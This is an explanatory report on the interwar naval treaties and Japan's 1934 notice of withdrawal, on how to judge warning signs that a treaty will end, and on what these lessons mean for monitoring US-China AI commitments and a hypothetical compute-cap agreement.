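# Warning signs before Japan left the naval treaties in 1934, and their use for monitoring AI agreements

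## The naval treaties and Japan's departure from them, 1921–1936

Two arms-control agreements limited the world's five largest navies between 1922 and 1936. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Time magazine called it the first successful agreement to limit armaments on a world scale. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added caps on American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both agreements lapsed at the end of 1936.

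Anyone monitoring an agreement between rival states, including any that the United States and China reach on artificial intelligence, would like to know whether outsiders could have foreseen Japan's exit from the naval treaties. That depends partly on what Japan had signed and how the treaties allowed a government to leave.

### The Washington Treaty of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes planned or under way, and had reason to fear the cost. The American government invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington, which opened on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the powers stop building battleships for ten years, scrap many of those they had, and fix the relative sizes of their fleets. The delegates signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17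 August 1923. The terms given here follow the State Department's text, published in Foreign Relations of the United States under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

The main limit was on "capital ships", meaning warships other than carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun wider than 8 inches. In practice these were battleships and battlecruisers. Each power accepted a maximum total tonnage for its capital ships and a separate maximum for its carriers.

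| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The American, British and Japanese figures were in the ratio 5:5:3, and Japanese politicians and admirals argued over this "ratio" for the next fourteen years. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American fleet. They expected to fight the American Pacific and Atlantic fleets one after the other, and thought they needed at least that many ships to win the first battle with enough left for the second. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted 60 per cent because he thought Japan would lose a building race against a much larger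 industrial economy. His chief naval aide, Kato Hiroharu (no relation, and also known as Kato Kanji), opposed him.

In return, Japan got a substantial concession. Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in many of their Pacific possessions, or to enlarge the repair facilities and coast defences already there. The American possessions covered included the Philippines and Guam, but not Hawaii. The British ones included Hong Kong, but not Singapore, which lies west of the 110th meridian, where the restriction began. Japan accepted the same limits on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and several of its island chains. Japan's position was much stronger than the 60 per cent ratio alone would imply, because its fleet was close to home and faced an opponent with no first-class base nearby.

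The five governments set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. They agreed only that no cruiser would exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, and several navies promptly began building cruisers of that size.

Article XXIII set the terms for leaving the treaty, which would run until at least 31 December 1936. Any government could end it on that date by giving notice at least two years earlier. If none did, the treaty would continue until two years after a government gave notice. One government's notice ended the treaty for all five. The notice had to go in writing to the American government, which would send certified copies to the others, and all five had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

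A notice sent in 1931 would have ended the treaty on 31 December 1936, and so would a notice sent on the last day of 1934. A Japanese government that had privately decided to leave would have gained no legal advantage by announcing it early, and would have given its rivals extra years to prepare. The date of the notice is therefore poor evidence of when Japan decided to leave.

### The London Treaty of 1930

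The London conference of 1930 addressed the gap in the limits on smaller warships. The Japanese cabinet settled its demands on 26 November 1929, and the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists them: 70 per cent of the American tonnage in all "auxiliary ships" (cruisers, destroyers and submarines), 70 per cent in heavy cruisers alone, and submarines at their existing 78,000 tons. Heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, were the closest thing to a battleship that anyone could still build.

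The delegates signed the treaty on 22 April 1930. The naval history site NavWeaps reproduces the text as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the table compares the treaty's limits with Japan's demands. The percentages and totals are calculated from the treaty's figures.

| Class | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American figure | Japan's demand in November 1929 |
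|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% | 70% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% | no separate demand |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% | no separate demand |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% | 78,000 tons |
| All four classes | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% | 70% |

Overall, Japan fell 1,290 tons short of the 70 per cent it wanted, less than the tonnage of one large destroyer. But it had to accept 60 per cent again in heavy cruisers, and it had to cut its submarine tonnage by about a third in exchange for parity with the Americans and the British.

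Senator David Reed of the American delegation and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, worked out a compromise on heavy cruisers. The United States had a right to eighteen and Japan to twelve, but under Article 18 the Americans planned to complete only fifteen by 1935. They would not finish the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. At 10,000 tons per American ship, Japan's 108,400 tons came to about 72 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage through 1935, and about 68 per cent if the sixteenth ship joined the fleet in 1936. The United States could not reach eighteen ships, which would reduce Japan's ratio to 60 per cent, until more than a year after the treaty expired.

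Some in Tokyo objected strongly to a ratio that would never bind during the life of the 1930 treaty, plausibly because it would have been the starting point for the next one. In Article 23, the governments agreed to meet again in 1935 to frame a replacement. They also agreed that nothing in the 1930 treaty would prejudice any party's position at that meeting, but Japan would still have found it harder to reject a ratio it had already accepted twice.

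The five powers also extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936, and Japan agreed to strip the battleship *Hiei* down to a training ship. Japan won permission to lay down up to 19,200 tons of replacement submarines ahead of schedule. Within a month of laying the keel of any ship covered by the limits, and within a month of completing it, each government had to send the others the date and the ship's tonnage, main dimensions and largest gun. The system relied on self-reporting, with no inspections. Under Article 21, if a country outside the three-power limits built enough to threaten one of the three, the threatened government could raise its own tonnage after telling the other two, which could then raise theirs in proportion.

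Unlike the Washington treaty, which ended only if a party gave notice, the London limits would expire on 31 December 1936 unless the parties agreed otherwise.

### The treaty faction and the fleet faction

Two institutions ran the Japanese navy. The Navy Ministry handled the budget, personnel and administration, and its minister sat in the cabinet. The Naval General Staff planned operations and commanded the fleet, and its chief answered to the Emperor, not the cabinet.

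The officers split over London roughly along that line. The treaty faction accepted limits as better than an arms race Japan could not afford. Its members included the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, his vice minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, and the admirals Okada Keisuke and Saito Makoto, according to the National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions*. The fleet faction opposed the ratios and wanted a larger navy. Its leaders in 1930 were Kato Hiroharu, who had dissented as an aide in 1921 and was now chief of the Naval General Staff, and his deputy, Suetsugu Nobumasa. Togo Heihachiro, who had destroyed the Russian fleet in 1905 and was Japan's most revered sailor, backed them.

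The civilian parties were also divided. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijuro and the chief delegate in London, Wakatsuki Reijiro, belonged to the Minseito party and backed the treaty, which suited their government's commitment to conciliatory diplomacy and spending restraint. Inukai Tsuyoshi and Hatoyama Ichiro of the rival Seiyukai party attacked it. According to the National Diet Library, Kato appeared at one point to have accepted the compromise, then tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty; his supporters charged that the cabinet had usurped the Emperor's right of supreme command by overriding Kato. Hamaguchi prevailed with the support of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen, and much of the public, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930.

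A man's faction did not determine what he later did in office. According to EBSCO's reference article on the renunciation, Okada was prime minister from July 1934 to March 1936, so an admiral of the treaty faction headed the government that ended the treaty.

### Chronology, 1930–1936

The dates of the 1934 talks come mostly from the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, the State Department's catalogue of its telegrams. The date of Foreign Minister Hirota Koki's January speech comes from the companion *List of Papers* on East Asia. The United States Government Printing Office's *Peace and War* (1943) dates the attack in Manchuria. Ambassador Saito's announcement appears in *No Ratios*, a press report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. The Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934) records the vote of the Privy Council, the Emperor's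 advisory body on treaties, and the Office of the Historian's *London Naval Conference, 1935* gives the length of the last conference.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April 1930 | Delegates sign the London Naval Treaty |
| 2 October 1930 | Japan ratifies the London treaty |
| 27 October 1930 | The American, British and Japanese governments deposit their ratifications in London |
| 14 November 1930 | A gunman shoots Prime Minister Hamaguchi |
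| 18 September 1931 | Japanese troops attack in Manchuria |
| 15 May 1932 | Naval officers kill Prime Minister Inukai |
| 27 March 1933 | Japan announces that it will leave the League of Nations |
| 1933–1934 | Navy Minister Osumi Mineo retires leading officers of the treaty faction |
| 31 January 1934 | Hirota speaks in the Diet, Japan's parliament, on naval ratios |
| 18 May 1934 | The British Cabinet decides to invite the United States and Japan to preliminary naval talks |
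| 18 June–19 July 1934 | American and British delegates hold the first session of talks in London |
| July 1934 | Okada becomes prime minister |
| By 7 September 1934 | Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku leaves for London with Japan's plan |
| 17 October–19 December 1934 | American, British and Japanese delegates hold the second session of talks |
| 25 October 1934 | The American delegation reports that it and the British find Japan's proposals unacceptable |
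| 24 November 1934 | Newspapers report from Philadelphia that Ambassador Saito has said Japan will give notice |
| 19 December 1934 | The Privy Council approves the notice |
| 29 December 1934 | Saito delivers the notice in Washington |
| 9 December 1935 | The London Naval Conference opens |
| January 1936 | Japan withdraws from the conference |
| 26 March 1936 | The conference closes |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the London limits lapse |

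### What the notice said

Saito Hiroshi, the Japanese ambassador in Washington (no relation of the admiral), called on Secretary of State Cordell Hull on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which a notice could still end the treaty in 1936. He brought four papers, which Hull described to the American embassy in London a few days later in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*. One was the formal note of denunciation, which was the legal act. Another was a "note verbale" recording what Foreign Minister Hirota had told Saito to say when he handed over the note. The other two were advance copies of press statements.

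Japan gave its reasons in the note verbale, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. The government's basic policy was to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels", or at least limit them as far as possible. It therefore considered continuing the treaty "inadmissible". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed, so it was acting alone under Article XXIII. Its delegates in London had been proposing to replace the ratios with a common upper limit, the same maximum tonnage for every main naval power. Japan also stated in the note that it had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement or to disturb international peace", and that it would keep negotiating for a new agreement to replace the old one.

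That assurance carried little weight as a commitment. When Hull's officials asked whether they should circulate the text to the other signatories, Saito replied that Hirota had meant him to deliver it only orally and that it was not part of the notice, although Japan would not object if the Americans passed it on. The formal note bound Japan to nothing beyond the two years the treaty already had to run, and it did not include the promise about the size of the navy.

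Hull answered in public the same day. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934), he conceded that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty, but argued against the principle behind Japan's case. Countries with different defensive needs could all have equal security, he argued, but equal fleets would not provide it. He also noted that the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936, which left two years to negotiate.

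The London conference opened on 9 December 1935, within the year that Article XXIII allowed. Japan walked out in January 1936, and the Americans, British and French concluded a much looser treaty without it. Japan still followed some of the old procedures until the existing treaties expired. In 1936, Britain invoked Article 21 to keep five light cruisers that it was due to scrap. Saito then informed Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, a separate letter under the same heading, that Japan would keep one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*.

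## What counts as a warning sign that a treaty will end

Saito's note gave the other naval powers two years' warning that the Washington treaty would end. In hindsight, several earlier events also look like warnings. Admirals complained about the ratios, a gunman shot the prime minister who had accepted them, and the navy minister retired officers who had defended them. Judging whether these events would have helped an observer at the time is harder, and it requires a stricter definition of a warning sign than an event that came before the treaty ended.

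### Three tests

A useful warning sign has to pass three tests.

A warning sign must have been visible at the time to someone outside the group making the decision. Historians can now read papers that no foreign embassy had in 1934, but a secret plan in Tokyo could not have warned anyone, however clearly it pointed towards withdrawal.

A warning sign must also come early enough to act on. How early depends on the action, since an ambassador can ask for a meeting within days but a shipyard needs years to build a cruiser. A power that learned of Japan's exit only from the notice still had two years before the limits lapsed, so an earlier sign was worth whatever time it added. Most international organisations make a departing member wait only six months to a year, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) note in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* The Privy Council's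 vote on 19 December 1934 came too late to count, because it was only ten days before the notice.

Finally, a warning sign must appear more often before agreements that end than before agreements that last. This is the hardest test to check, because it means studying the agreements where nothing went wrong. Japan demanded 70 per cent of the American fleet before its exit, but Japanese planners had also wanted 70 per cent in 1921 and the cabinet had asked for it again in 1929, and both times Japan signed a treaty within months. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears before endings than before survivals. A sign with a ratio of one doesn't help predict whether an agreement will end.

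### Causes, triggers and the notice

A cause makes leaving a treaty attractive, but it can be present for years without the country leaving. The Japanese navy's belief that it could not defeat the United States with a fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one was a cause. Kato Hiroharu held that belief in 1921, thirteen years before Japan gave notice that it would leave. An observer who knew about it had reason to think Japan might leave one day, but no reason to expect it in 1934 rather than 1924.

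A warning sign need not help cause a treaty's end. Foreign Minister Hirota's speech on naval ratios in January 1934 probably did little to bring about Japan's exit, but foreign diplomats could read it eleven months before Japan gave notice.

A trigger determines when a government moves to leave a treaty. In Japan's case it was the deadline at the end of 1934 for giving notice to leave in 1936, combined with the failure of the London talks that autumn. Triggers usually come too late to be useful warnings, but a deadline written into a treaty is an exception. Everyone had known about this one since 1922, so foreign governments knew when to pay attention, but not what Japan would decide.

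A warning sign should predict a state's notice of withdrawal, and its lead time is the time between the sign and the notice. A state that gives notice does not always leave. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability, and took the notice back after winning the changes it wanted.

### Four ways an agreement can fail

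Japan used the exit clause, which is only one of the ways arms agreements break down. The United States also used an exit clause in 2002, when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its 1972 agreement with Moscow to limit missile defences.

A government can also stay in a treaty and secretly break it. North Korea did this under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, contrasts this with the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left because its missile defence plans would have violated the treaty, whereas North Korea invoked the exit clause in 2003 after it had already violated its obligations. Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, notes that North Korea completed its withdrawal after other countries had caught it cheating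 for a second time.

A third route is suspension, in which a government stops carrying out its obligations without formally leaving. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Inspections and notifications ended after that, according to the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS (2026). A fourth route is expiry. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and the London limits of 1930 had also expired.

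A sign that a government plans to leave a treaty can be useless for detecting one that is cheating. Officials who want to leave have to win over colleagues and often the public, so they have reason to criticise the treaty openly. A cheating government has reason to praise the treaty, because the other parties stay bound by the limits while it survives. The cheating government also keeps its seat in the treaty's meetings and inspection bodies, which Helfer points out a departing state gives up. Someone who monitored only speeches could therefore notice a planned departure but miss cheating, which would show up in physical evidence, such as a ship heavier than its owner had declared.

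If an agreement expires in eighteen months and nobody has scheduled talks on a successor, that is a bad sign even if relations are calm. Suspension may follow a quarrel about something the treaty does not cover, so a monitor who reads only treaty business could miss the warning.

One kind of treaty failure can also be a sign that another is coming. Russia's suspension of New START gave about three years' warning that the treaty might lapse without renewal. The discovery that North Korea was cheating was a reason to expect it to give notice of withdrawal.

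### Choosing signs when the ending is known

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects anyone who reads the Japanese record from 1934 backwards. There was plenty of hostility to the naval treaties between 1930 and 1934, and it is easy to arrange it into a steady progression towards withdrawal.

Some events before Japan's 1934 notice of withdrawal suggested that it would stay in the naval treaties. Japan ratified the London treaty in October 1930 over the objections of the chief of its Naval General Staff. Okada, who belonged to the treaty faction, became prime minister less than six months before the notice, and a foreign diplomat could reasonably have found his appointment reassuring. Someone compiling a list of warning signs from the outcome would not think to include it.

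A historian who avoids hindsight bias can still be misled by studying only agreements that ended. Those cases can show how often a sign came before an ending, but not how often it appeared and no ending followed. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 doctoral thesis by Bang-Jensen, avoids this problem by comparing two African members of the International Criminal Court. Burundi and South Africa each went through an event that sharpened their conflict with the court. Burundi left, while South Africa threatened to leave but stayed and planned to seek a ruling from the International Court of Justice on its conflicting obligations. A study of Burundi alone would have suggested that such a clash was a strong sign of exit, although only one of the two countries left.

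A practical way to identify warning signs is to write down what counts as one before looking at the cases, include agreements that survived, and date each sign by what people could read at the time.

### What one sign is worth

Even a good warning sign is weaker evidence than it looks when treaties rarely end. The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for arms agreements.

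Suppose that, out of 1,000 agreements, 50 end within a given two-year window and 950 last. If a sign appears before 80 per cent of the endings and in 20 per cent of the agreements that last, it will appear in 40 agreements that end and 190 that last. An agreement with the sign therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of ending, or about 17 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for all the agreements.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the sign appears, the odds that an agreement will end are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 4 (80 divided by 20) gives odds of 4 to 19, again a probability of about 17 per cent. If the sign does not appear, the probability falls to 1.3 per cent, because only 10 of the remaining 770 agreements end.

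Whether something counts as a warning sign depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often agreements of that kind end whether or not the sign appears, and on how often the sign is a false alarm. Throughout the table, the sign precedes 80 per cent of endings.

| Agreements that end within two years | Probability of ending if the sign also precedes 20% of survivals | Probability of ending if the sign also precedes 5% of survivals |
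|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the middle row, cutting false alarms among surviving treaties from 20 to 5 per cent raises the probability that a treaty showing the sign will end from 17 to 46 per cent. If the sign instead preceded every ending, with false alarms still at 20 per cent, the probability would rise only to about 21 per cent. A monitor therefore has more to gain from looking for behaviour that is unusual among contented members than from trying to catch every departure. Several signs together can raise the probability further, provided they do not all result from the same event.

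A 17 per cent chance is enough to justify asking for a meeting or assigning more analysts, since those steps do little harm if the alarm is false. Starting to build ships would be much riskier, because the alarm would be false about five times in six and the other side might respond by leaving the treaty.

### What studies of treaty exit have found

Helfer made the first systematic count of departures from treaties among three or more states. He found 1,547 departures between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. But of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, with a share of 14 per cent among those from the first five years after the war. Some departures were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention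 to join its replacement.

These figures make the 5 per cent in the worked example look far too high for treaties in general. If 5 per cent of agreements ended every two years, about 40 per cent would be gone within twenty years. The 5 per cent may not be too high for arms agreements between rivals. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, lists 29 agreements on non-nuclear arms since 1919, including the Washington and London naval treaties. One never took effect. Lippert classes 16 of the other 28 as no longer valid, including all four naval treaties on the list. Some of the 16 were peace terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. The list does not give end dates, so we cannot calculate a two-year rate from it.

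Threats to leave are the most obvious sign to test. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They report that, by some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

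Threats to withdraw are useful warning signs, even though most are false alarms. Countries hold thousands of memberships in these organisations (the United States alone belongs to about 90), so three or four withdrawals a year is a fraction of one per cent of the total. If one threat in ten leads to an exit, an exit is many times more likely after a threat.

The same authors find that governments are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from other members' and when their relative power is declining, because a declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later. Japan in 1934 fits this in one respect, since its heavy cruiser strength relative to the American fleet was due to fall as American yards completed the ships the London treaty allowed. Nationalism and populism were poor predictors, since many nationalist governments never leave anything. Withdrawals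 also sometimes cluster because political turmoil leads one country to leave several organisations. Japan's announcement in March 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, 21 months before its naval notice, is therefore a reasonable candidate for a warning sign.

Bang-Jensen identified over 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and divided their motives into principled and pragmatic. In a principled exit, a government leaves because it rejects the rule itself, whether or not anyone would enforce it. In a pragmatic exit, it leaves to avoid a penalty for something it has done or plans to do. A principled exit should therefore show up in arguments about the treaty's fairness, and a pragmatic one in activities the treaty forbids. Japan's stated objection in 1934 was to the principle of unequal ratios, but its navy also had a pragmatic motive because it wanted more ships than its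 quota allowed, so both kinds of evidence are worth checking.

She also found that the countries most prone to leaving treaties included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all strongly committed to international cooperation. A long record of exits is therefore a poor sign of hostility to such cooperation. Exit was more likely when a treaty's obligations were precise or when it gave authority to an outside body. The naval treaties were precise, with tonnage set out in tables.

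*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a study of two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001, found that non-democracies were more likely to end alliances early when the domestic groups that kept their leaders in power changed. Allies usually share an enemy, so the finding may not apply to treaties between rivals, but it is a reason to watch who gains and loses office.

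Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested whether leaving a treaty harms later cooperation. He compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty, counting how often each group joined other treaties to which the departing state already belonged. The two groups followed parallel trends before the exit, but the members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties over the seven years after it. An analyst who judged goodwill by how often countries joined new treaties would generally have seen no warning.

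Schmidt thinks that few treaty exits come as a surprise, because failed negotiations and threats usually precede them. His example is France's departure from NATO's agreement on the status of foreign troops. NATO officials began preparing for it in 1965, before France announced its decision in March 1966.

### How few of these cases are arms agreements

Schmidt's data cover 2,579 treaties from 1945 to 2010. He concentrates on the first state to leave each treaty unilaterally, which gives 222 exits. Only nine of those were from security treaties, and that category includes alliance arrangements like the one France left, so the number of exits from arms limits may be smaller. Ahlström called the American withdrawal of 2002 and the North Korean withdrawal of 2003 unprecedented in modern arms control.

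The large datasets also omit two-party treaties, the agreements most like a deal between two rivals. Helfer and Schmidt both excluded them, partly because United Nations records on them are less complete and often do not show which side ended the treaty. The ABM Treaty and New START are therefore missing. Their counts also miss governments that quietly stop complying.

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that when one member leaves a treaty with many members, the treaty normally continues for the rest, whereas a two-party treaty ends for both. A 3.5 per cent chance that some member has left a treaty is therefore not a 3.5 per cent chance that the treaty has collapsed. The Washington treaty had five parties but, like a two-party treaty, ended for all of them when one left.

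Nine exits are too few to show precisely how often a sign comes before one. If a sign had preceded seven of the nine, the best estimate would be 78 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 40 to 97 per cent. Judging the sign's value as a warning would also require estimating how often it appeared in the security treaties that nobody left.

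## The AI agreements between the United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China have no AI treaty comparable to the naval treaties. By late November 2026 they had made four much looser commitments: a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. None of these limits how much AI either country may build, so there is no ratio to dispute. Neither government has published a procedure for giving notice of withdrawal from them.

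Commitments like these can still fail, but most of the warning signs from Japan in the 1930s apply only to agreements that limit something. We therefore need to consider a hypothetical AI agreement that sets limits, as well as the real agreements.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2023, under President Biden, the two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the results were modest. The most significant came in November 2024, when Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Outsiders would struggle to check that promise, because it concerns procedures and software inside each country's nuclear command.

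Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel disappeared when the American administration changed, along with the State Department post that helped run it, and attributes this mainly to who staffed the channel. The only earlier AI dialogue between the two governments ended within a year of its first meeting, and it did not take a quarrel over AI to end it. The date of the American election and the participants' job titles would have been more informative than hostile speeches, and someone watching for such speeches would have missed the danger.

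### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and China afterwards announced a new AI dialogue without giving a date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for an incident channel in talks with Chinese officials just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

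The two governments published their results separately, in similar terms. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which covers AI in three sentences. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which has the same three elements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", promised the next exchange "by" November, and added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

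The difference in names matters because neither account explains what an incident is. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche described a case the channel is meant for, in which AI agents accidentally get into sensitive Chinese or American systems and the government responsible needs a way to assure the other that it is not attacking.

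The London Naval Treaty set exact rules for reporting new ships, so a missing report was plainly a breach. But if one side reports nothing on the new AI channel, the other can't tell whether the silent side has broken its commitment or decided that nothing serious happened.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry placed the first session of the dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Officials who already meet about tariffs have a reason to keep meeting, which may protect the dialogue, but a trade dispute could also interrupt it. The current tariff truce runs only to 10 January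 2027, and China threatened countermeasures in November after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips.

### The November exchange and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next session for the 27th and that preparations were under way in the trade channel. That report came out before the meeting, so it is evidence that the session was planned, but not that it took place.

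Trump and Xi had met in the meantime, on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent was more specific, saying in a television interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

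No written statement released after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA. In describing it, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then spoke of "major" actions and operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

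Trump gave a third description. On 20 November he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. He had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

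An unwritten understanding can end without notice. Either government could privately change its mind, or later say it had meant something narrower. The earliest visible sign would probably be a discrepancy between what American and Chinese officials say they agreed. But the September and November accounts already differ in small ways, and those differences are a poor warning sign because they were there from the start, when relations were improving.

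According to an Associated Press report carried by the Greek site Dnews, *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, Trump expected to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting since May. The summit was unlikely to produce limits on AI. Stan (2026) had reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, that Washington would press the members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

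### What an agreement with limits might contain

Few specialists expect an AI arms control treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that one was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An expert quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, also called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow topics such as safety testing and incident reporting.

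Proposals for stricter agreements usually focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute can be counted in operations, and large amounts of it require specialised chips, buildings and electricity, whereas there is no reliable unit for how capable a model is. A limit could apply to each country's total compute, like a limit on the tonnage of a whole fleet, or to a single training run, like the Washington treaty's 35,000-ton maximum for one battleship. A limit on single runs is simpler to define and leaves each country free to use as much compute as it likes to run models it has already trained.

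To support a cap, governments would have to declare their large data centres, so that the other side knew where to look, and accept some form of inspection. They would also need to settle how long the agreement lasts and how a party leaves it. A long notice period gives the remaining party time to respond. But AI changes quickly, and a government may refuse to sign an agreement that it cannot leave for years.

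The table sets out one hypothetical agreement as a test case for the signs from Japan. Its figures are illustrative.

| Term | Hypothetical AI agreement | Naval counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No more than 10²⁷ operations to train any one model, including later training of the same model; the same cap for both countries | Tonnage limits for each fleet, with Japan at 60% of the American figure for capital ships |
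| Coverage | Every organisation in either country, and its companies' work abroad | Each government's own warships |
| Declarations | Location, power supply and chip count of every site with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, every three months; any training run above 10²⁶ operations, within a month of its start | Main details of each ship, within a month of laying the keel and again on completion |
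| Inspection | Up to ten declared sites a year in each country | None |
| Duration | At least five years, then until a party gives notice | At least until the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice |
| Notice of termination | Twelve months, in writing; notice by one party ends the agreement for both | Two years, in writing; notice by one party ended the Washington treaty for all five |

The first chance to leave comes at the end of the fifth year, so the first deadline for notice falls at the end of the fourth. Japan met a similar deadline with two days to spare in December 1934.

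An equal cap resembles the common upper limit that Japan proposed in 1934, but it would lead to a different complaint. Japan wanted equality because it had the smaller allowance. Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in AI chips. If so, the United States would reach the cap first and might be the one asking for a higher limit.

### How inspectors would check the cap

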